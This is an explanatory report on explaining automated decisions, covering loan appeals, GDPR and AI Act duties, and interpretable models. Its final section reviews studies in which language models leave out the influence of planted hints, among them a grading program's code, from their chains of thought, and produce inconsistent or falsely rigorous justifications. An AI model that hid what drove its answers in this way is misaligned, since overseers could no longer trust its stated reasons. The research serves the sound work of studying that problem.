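If 40 of 100 models would approve an applicant the lender refused, that is a strong reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal automatically. The 40% describes the lender's procedure and isn't the probability that this refusal is wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, all 60 models that refused are right. Even a unanimous result can be wrong, because all the models can share a fault in the training data. The lender should draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's case, because otherwise it could keep only those that agree with its decision.

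The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that were missing from the model's input. If a detector flags a student's essay as cheating, the student might produce dated drafts. A loan applicant might present a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem that extra information does not, on average, lead an ideal predictor to make more wrong decisions.

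The theorem holds for a lender that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail for a stricter one. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and faces 100 similar applicants, 85 of whom will repay. It approves them all and makes 15 errors. New evidence then splits the applicants into two halves, one with a 95% repayment rate and the other with 75%. The lender approves the first half, refuses the second, and makes 40 errors on average. The total cost of its errors still falls, because an 80% threshold makes sense only if a default costs the lender four times as much as a missed good customer. The theorem also assumes that the lender has the extra information about everybody, but in an appeal applicants choose what to send, and few will send facts that count against them.

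### When a counterfactual is enough to start an appeal

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contestability. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual alone can sometimes meet this standard. For example, a rejected job applicant has good reason to demand a review if they would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave discrimination aside and ask only whether a decision matches the lender's own standards.

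One counterfactual rarely both reveals discrimination and helps a person change the decision, because the first requires changing race, sex or age and the second requires changing something the person can control. Testing each characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

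A lender also has little incentive to send a counterfactual that might lead to an appeal. It could tell the applicant with the false default only that a longer credit history would have led to approval. That would be true, and the change would be as small as any other, but the applicant would never learn about the default. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find such errors, and that the bank should ask the customer to check the record.

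They also consider a patient whom a model flags for chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave the body with too much iron. He can learn which pattern to dispute from the counterfactual "if you were not vegan", but he needs medical knowledge to see that the pattern doesn't apply to him.

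Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the field. Lenders and other model owners would have to limit the number of questions, because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. The toy lender's applicant could work out the entire rule with seven questions. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited access. They and Huang and Grote disagree mainly about how much an oddity in the model near the applicant should count. Since most models make errors somewhere near most people, reviewing a decision whenever there is an oddity nearby would mean reviewing almost every decision. An odd pattern like the one in the German credit data seems a better reason to examine the model than to reopen one decision.

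### What the law requires lenders to explain

When a machine alone makes a significant decision about a person, the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15(1)(h)) and lets them state their view and contest the decision (Article 22(3)). *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still described it as unsettled whether these rights amounted to a duty to explain. National courts often asked for little. Górski reports that a Dutch appeal court required only the general weights of the factors, not the reasons for the individual result.

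In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled much of what a company must tell a person about an automated decision (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, and the complexity of the system would not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

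An earlier judgment, in the SCHUFA case of 2023, closed a loophole by ruling that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that they were still under negotiation.

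The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans, because Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and request a review. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Górski complains that "logic" could still mean anything from a notice that the bank used AI to a full set of equations.

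Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide these explanations.

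The date from which Article 86 applies is open to argument. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that everything not postponed began to apply on the original date, so someone could argue that the right already exists. But the right depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice it follows the later date.

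Loan applicants may rarely need Article 86, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore replaces it for credit scoring. Article 86 will probably matter most to people such as job applicants, when a manager makes the final decision with an AI system's help.

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders could not avoid this duty by claiming that their models were too complex. It withdrew those statements in May 2025, but the duty remains. Colorado will require explanations of other consequential decisions from January 2027.

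The table applies each duty to the toy lender.

| Law | What the lender must explain | A possible answer to the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | "We recorded a stable income, a default and a short history. We require two of three conditions. Without the default, or with a long history, we would have approved you." |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The logic, risks and effects of the automated processing | The same, with an offer of human review |
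| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "An automated rule decided your case. The default and the short history settled it." |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | "Recorded default; short credit history." |

The American notice is the shortest and doesn't say what would have been enough for approval. But it would alert the applicant to a default recorded in error, which a letter with a single counterfactual might not.

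Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision. Their argument is convincing for wrong inputs, because people can see their data and have it corrected, and fairly convincing for new facts, because people can state their view. It is less convincing for predictive multiplicity, because the regulation tells companies to minimise errors but doesn't mention other models they could have trained.

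### How well the methods meet these duties

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten explanation methods against the AI Act. It interprets Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, short and stable, and rates each method from 1 to 5 on these properties. SHAP had the highest overall score, 0.80 out of 1. DiCE, which produces counterfactuals, got the lowest mark for stability because its answers change from one run to the next.

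The researchers used expert judgement to revise a chatbot's estimates into the ratings, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The ranking also depends heavily on stability, which doesn't appear in Article 86. DiCE scores about 0.67 by their formula, but without the stability requirement it would score 0.80 and tie with SHAP. A lender could avoid some of DiCE's instability by running the tool several times and listing all the answers. The rest is of a kind that Fokkema and colleagues showed to be unavoidable when an explanation offers recourse.

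SHAP also deserves less than full marks for faithfulness for this purpose. Its scores for the toy lender's applicant include +1/6 for income, which had no effect on the refusal, and the scores mean little without the baseline. A list of such numbers probably wouldn't count as intelligible under Case C-203/22. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts found explanations from XAI methods hard to understand and thought that information was missing. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), a review of European law that includes data protection and product liability, found that each area of law requires explanations to have different properties, and that current methods don't fully provide them, especially faithfulness and an indication of how certain the explanation is.

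Górski concludes that lenders should give a justification instead of a technical explanation. We expect judges to set out the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe their brain activity. An applicant needs the same kind of reasons to respond to a refusal. But a judge's written reasons are supposed to be the actual grounds for the judgment, whereas a bank could write an equally persuasive letter about a refusal that its model reached on other grounds. The Court of Justice's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" rules out such a letter, so a lender still needs a faithful account of its model before it can write the justification.

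## Using an interpretable model instead of an opaque one

A lender with a readable model doesn't need a separate explanation method, because it can take the reasons for refusing a loan from the model itself. The model may be less accurate than an opaque one, by an amount that depends mainly on the kind of data and on how small the model has to be for people to read it.

### How to read the main types

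A sparse scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. The toy lender uses one, giving one point for each true statement and approving the loan at two points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a larger example, which estimates the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested within three years.

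| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets 2 points. Anyone can check this on paper and see that one fewer arrest would lower the estimate to 50%.

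The table looks handmade, but a program called RiskSLIM chose the facts and points from data. Programs of this kind look for the best compromise between error and size. For models made of logical rules, Rudin writes the task as

$$\min_{f}\;\big(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}\big)+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

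Short decision trees are also readable. One kind is a rule list, in which the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. The CORELS program produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

The size of a rule depends on the type of model used to express it. If a lender approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 20 conditions, a scoring system needs only 20 entries, but a decision tree needs 352,716 endpoints because it has to track the count separately along every path.

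A generalised additive model (GAM) uses curves instead of fixed points. Its score is

$$s(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where each $f_i$ is a curve for one input and each $f_{ij}$ is a two-dimensional chart for a pair of inputs. To read the model, you look up the applicant's values on each chart and add the results. The pairwise terms let it express that, say, a large loan is riskier for someone with a short credit history. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used version, builds each chart from many tiny trees that use only one input or one pair.

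These charts can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. Caruana and colleagues trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma patients probably did better because doctors treated them sooner and more aggressively, so a hospital that used the score to decide who needed treatment could have endangered them. A doctor who sees the asthma chart can set that term to zero.

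Individual pixels have no meaning, so interpretable models for images need another approach. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A person can correct a wrong concept and see how the prediction changes. Prototype networks, which Rudin describes, compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. In both types, only the last step is interpretable, because an ordinary neural network still detects the concepts or measures the similarity. A user can see that the model rated two heads as similar, but not why.

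### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates most of the original's behaviour, a narrower definition than the one used so far in this report. Her argument has five premises.

Readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful. When Rudin and colleagues predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They gained far more by reading the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well. Rudin also compares a rule list produced by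 the CORELS algorithm with COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict reoffending. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is weaker evidence than the other examples because experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that a rule list can match the best opaque model.

Rudin's second premise is that explanations "must be wrong". Like Afroogh and colleagues, she argues that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If an imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%. A lender that runs both models can find those cases by comparing the outputs for each applicant, but a reader can't. Two models can also reach the same output in different ways. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded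 that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation can use race even if the original doesn't.

The premise is convincing for explanations that imitate a whole model, but it doesn't apply to a proved sufficient reason for one decision. Such proofs are infeasible for the largest models, so the premise still applies to many of the explanations that people receive.

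The third premise is that even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". They look nearly identical, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023), Crook, Schlüter and Speith reply that such a map can still reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. They add that a complete explanation can contain so much detail that it hides a fault.

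The fourth premise concerns facts outside the model. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the model would notice this, but a list of its inputs would be enough to warn them. Even a readable model doesn't show how many points a more serious crime should add.

Rudin's last premise is that complicated procedures make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries. This is a good reason to use fewer inputs, but an opaque model with five inputs would have the same advantage.

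The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise. If readable models were much less accurate, their other benefits would have to outweigh many more wrong decisions.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin explains the success of simple models with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

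$$R_\varepsilon=\Big\{f\in F:\; L(f)\leq \min_{g\in F}L(g)+\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

Here $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the error and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the user accepts. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

The toy lender helps show when the set of similarly accurate models is large. Suppose its three inputs divide applicants into eight equally common types, and that 80% of applicants repay in each type it approves but only 20% in each type it refuses. Its rule then predicts repayment correctly 80% of the time. Changing the decision for even one type lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, so none of the other 255 possible models comes within 2.5 points of the rule's accuracy.

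If the repayment rates are 55% and 45% instead, each change lowers accuracy by only 1.25 points, and 37 of the 256 models are within 2.5 points of the best. One of them, "approve everyone with a stable income", uses a single input.

The Rashomon set, meaning all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, tends to be large when the outcome is hard to predict from the inputs. Loan repayment and reoffending are hard to predict because they depend on events that the inputs don't record. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model, so there is much less reason to expect an accurate simple model for tasks where the input nearly determines the right answer, such as recognising a bird or completing a line of code.

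Crook and colleagues object that Rudin doesn't prove that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. They are right, although she says only that simple models "often" exist. They also point out that a large enough tree is unreadable, and that knowing a good model exists doesn't make it easy to find. Finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, but the difficulty varies in practice, and CORELS found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

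A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because GAMs with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 2025). Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, each faithful to the lender's own model. An income curve shows how one model uses income, which may not be how income affects repayment.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

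Several comparisons have found that interpretable models perform as well as opaque ones, or nearly as well, on tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns). In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability.

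*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks them by Elo rating, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Boosted ensembles such as LightGBM were still strong contenders. These models add up many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks had caught up with them, but only when given more computing time and combined into ensembles.

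"No strict trade-off" means only that an interpretable model doesn't always perform worse than opaque models. It could still perform worse on most datasets, though perhaps by margins too small to matter. A lender needs to know how much worse, which Elo ratings don't show.

A measure called improvability comes closer. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's error, averaged over datasets. If a method has an error rate of 4% on a dataset and the best method has 3%, the difference counts as 25%, so a large percentage can correspond to a small absolute difference. The table gives results from an October 2026 leaderboard of 41 methods, published in *TabAbax* (2026). The first three methods are tuned ensembles.

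| Method | 44 datasets with numerical outcomes | All 142 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 14.4% | 23.5% |
| LightGBM | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 3.5% | 7.8% |

The last two are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained on many tables that can then make predictions for a new table without further training. They have raised the standard that a readable model has to meet, because the boosted trees Rudin used for comparison are no longer the most accurate option. On TabArena's datasets, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1747 for EXAONE-Tabular, another foundation model, and 1394 for CatBoost, a leading boosted ensemble. That gap implies that CatBoost would beat EXAONE-Tabular on about one dataset in nine.

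The linear model still won 25% of its comparisons with other methods in the October leaderboard, so a simple model is sometimes good enough even by this standard. The leaderboard doesn't include EBMs, which would probably do much better than linear models.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but perform worse where interactions among many inputs dominate. For example, suppose a rule approves applicants when exactly one or all three of three statements about them are true. A GAM that adds terms for single inputs and pairs of inputs cannot reproduce this rule, whatever the approval threshold. Few lenders would want such a rule, but some scientific data contain complicated interactions.

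*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable models on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best overall. When the outcome was a number, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was statistically indistinguishable from EBMs. When the outcome was yes or no, EBMs had only a slight lead, and nothing about a dataset reliably predicted which model would do best. A developer who wants a readable model therefore has to try several.

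Billa and colleagues also found that searching for optimal sparse trees produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with slightly lower accuracy, but took about 100 times as long. The extra time matters little for a lender that retrains its model once a month.

Opaque models may also help to build readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that takes a table as input and produces the curves of a GAM in one pass. The network is opaque, but the lender makes decisions with the curves, which are readable.

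### When a readable model is hard to read

A model can belong to a readable type and still be too large to follow. A GAM with 30 inputs can have 30 curves and 435 pairwise charts. Each one is easy to read, but nobody can keep them all in mind. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Developers can limit the number of terms, but each term they remove may reduce accuracy. Benchmarks that compare types of model usually let each model be as large as it needs to be for accuracy, so a GAM that scores well may be too large for any loan officer to follow.

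An applicant needs to understand less of the model than a loan officer does. To explain one refusal, the lender can list the terms that lowered the applicant's score the most, and the list will be faithful to the model even if the whole model is too long to read. As with attribution scores, the lender has to state the baseline used for comparison.

Even a model short enough to read may not help people. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues studied two public-policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin's first premise. But they found that people didn't necessarily understand readable models better than opaque ones with explanations, and suggested that extra information about a model can confuse its users. This weakens the argument that readable models help users, though auditors still have a reason to want them,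 since they can check exactly what a readable model does.

### Why one curve cannot describe the trade-off

DARPA's 2016 call for research on explainable AI included a chart in which better-performing types of model were less explainable. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes. She adds that it is drawn for a fixed dataset, whereas a team that understands its model can improve the data and train again.

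Crook and colleagues accept much of this, but argue that Rudin's comparison is unfair. She allows experts months to design better inputs for the interpretable model, but doesn't ask how well they could explain an opaque model in the same time. Crook and colleagues therefore add development time as a third dimension, alongside performance and explainability. For a given development time, the possible trade-offs between the other two form a curve. More time moves the whole curve outwards, so a team may be able to improve both.

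The position of the curve also depends on the team's expertise and the task. In image recognition and language, researchers spent decades designing inputs by hand and got poor results until neural networks learned to construct their own. Crook and colleagues take this as evidence that some tasks contain patterns too complex for simple models. Even when people know what matters, such as the shape of an ear, they often can't describe it in pixels.

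Adding time makes the picture more realistic, but their chart still shows explainability from 0% to 100% with no definition of the percentages. A developer can avoid this problem by first deciding what readers need, such as a scoring system with at most eight entries, and then measuring how accurate such a model can be after a month's work. Repeating the test with 15 entries shows how much accuracy a longer model would gain.

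### Language models that are readable by design

Scoring systems can't write essays, so an interpretable language model has to be a neural network whose parts people can understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build one in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights, the parameters that connect its internal units, are nonzero. Each unit is therefore connected to many others, and a single concept can be spread over many units.

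Gao and colleagues trained small models, typically with eight layers, on Python code alone. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it well, called a circuit, while holding every other unit at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. When they disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

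One circuit determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections.

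Another circuit decides how many brackets are needed to close a list. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They inferred that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, since it predicted a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

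However, the evidence covers only simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each. Some units still took part in several unrelated tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that holding the other units at their average values is a weaker test than letting them vary.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. This makes it more plausible that people could read a sparse model without first choosing a task, though the models studied were also small.

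The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, a sparse equivalent of a model that cost £10 million to train would cost between £1 billion and £10 billion. This is partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, and they gain little from zeros scattered irregularly through a block.

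Better software could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. So far, they have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both ability and readability, but requires more computation.

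A sparse model as capable as today's best would still not be readable as a whole. The theoretical limit on short explanations would apply to it too, and Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large. They also trained a sparse model to stand in for an existing ordinary one, but its users again have to ask whether it is faithful to the original.

### Where developers can make the substitution today

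A readable model is most justified when a decision depends on a few dozen meaningful inputs and the outcome is hard to predict. Predictions of reoffending, much credit scoring and many medical risk scores fit this description. A lender should train an explainable boosting machine and a scoring system alongside the best opaque model and compare them on its own data. If the readable model is half a percentage point less accurate, the lender will make about 50 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants. It can weigh those mistakes against the errors that staff and applicants will catch because they can read the model.

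Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter one would ban an opaque model whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable ones. The milder rule seems better because small differences in accuracy are common, so the stricter rule could lead to disputes about what counts as equal. The milder rule would also give regulators the figures they need to decide whether a stricter rule is worth having.

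For tabular data with complicated interactions between variables, an interpretable model may lose too much accuracy, and only a test on the actual data can show whether it does. For images, prototype networks have come close to the accuracy of the opaque networks they were built from, but only their final step is interpretable. For open-ended language tasks, no interpretable model comes close to the ability of current systems.

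A developer can still combine the two approaches when the input is text and the decision is simple. A language model could read an applicant's letters and bank statements and fill in a short form, and a scoring system could then make the decision from the form. The applicant could check every entry on the form and every point in the score. Only the language model's reading of the documents would remain opaque, and a person could check the form against the documents.

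## Asking a language model for its reasons

A lender that uses a language model to read bank statements can ask the model why it recorded "no stable income". The model replies in plain English within seconds, and the lender needs neither access to the parameters nor a separate explanation method. This is the easiest kind of explanation to get and the most common. But the reply may not match what the model computed, and a reader usually can't tell from the text whether it does.

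### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. A justification is text that it writes afterwards, when someone asks for its reasons. Each fragment the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a chain of thought can affect the answer, but a justification comes too late to do so.

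Neither has to be faithful. The model does a huge amount of arithmetic for every fragment of text, and almost none of it appears in the text. The question alone may determine the answer before the model writes any steps. Training doesn't remove this problem. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) that the usual training for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, gives no incentive to get the intermediate steps right or to spell out the reasoning.

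A language model's justification for an answer can contain information about the computation that produced the answer, although nothing guarantees that it does. While the model writes the justification, it still has the internal values that it computed for the question and the answer, and these can influence the new text. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a justification is just another run of the model, and that the text can't reflect the model's parameters and internal values if the model can't draw on them while writing it. The model's access to its earlier values makes that condition doubtful.

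### The planted-hint experiment

Researchers can't read a model's true reasons directly, but they can plant one and see whether the text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the steps of a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
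2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Count how many of the new chains of thought mention the hint as a reason.

The hint is the only difference between the two questions, so it presumably caused the change in the answer, and a complete explanation would mention it. But a model can give different outputs to identical inputs, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, so some answers would have changed without a hint.

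In one of Turpin and colleagues' tests, the correct option was in the same position in every example in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. In their chains of thought, the models never mentioned the position and argued for whichever option they had chosen.

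Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint, including an expert's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and the code of a grading program. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not a sign that the model has disclosed its reasons. When models were trained in a setting that rewarded using hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

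*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. In these cases, the models mentioned the hint between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The low rates for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models.

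Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young thinks this shows that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

The test may be less informative for newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that capable models increasingly ignore planted hints, which leaves few changed answers to examine. However, *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found that every model it tested still followed simple hints without disclosing it. Some models did this at a rate only 3 percentage points above the no-hint baseline, but GPT-5.5's rate was 38 points above it.

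### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer must be yes, and asked each of 15 models every question ten times.

When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no. Its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model again answered no, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning between continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing. Over 200 runs of each question, the model answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

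The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well here even though it left out three quarters of the hints that changed its answers. The two results are compatible because the hint experiment counts only cases in which a hidden influence changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs. A model that is poor at reporting such influences can still have a low overall rate of unfaithful answers if they rarely affect it.

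The inconsistent answers could also arise simply because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and argued differently, which recall can't explain. In most of the other pairs, the facts changed, such as two different release dates for one film. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model picked facts to fit its answer, but the evidence for this is weaker.

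Arcuschin and colleagues also found false claims of rigour in mathematics. On one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for $n=2$, wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints, and concluded that no solution exists for any $n\geq 2$. The final answer was correct, but the text contained no proof. In a new conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought is better for finding reasons to reject an output than for certifying that it is correct.

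Reasoning can also mislead by omission. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes chains of thought that give no false reasons but leave out important parts of a decision, so a reader could not predict the model's action from them.

### Whether a chain of thought counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's chain of thought doesn't explain its answer, at least without further checks. For it to count as an explanation, they require the steps to be sound, the answer to depend on them, and the text to include every relevant cause. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, they estimate that 244 treat the chains as a way to interpret the model.

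Their main theoretical argument is that a transformer computes many things in parallel, while a text is a single sequence. A model asked for $\sqrt{144}$ might simultaneously recall that $12\times12=144$, match the problem to similar ones and calculate the root. The text describes at most one of these methods. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12.

This argument shows that the text is incomplete, but not that it is false. If a language model decides to refuse the toy lender's applicant partly by counting conditions and partly by recalling similar applicants, a text that mentions only the counting is true but omits the recall.

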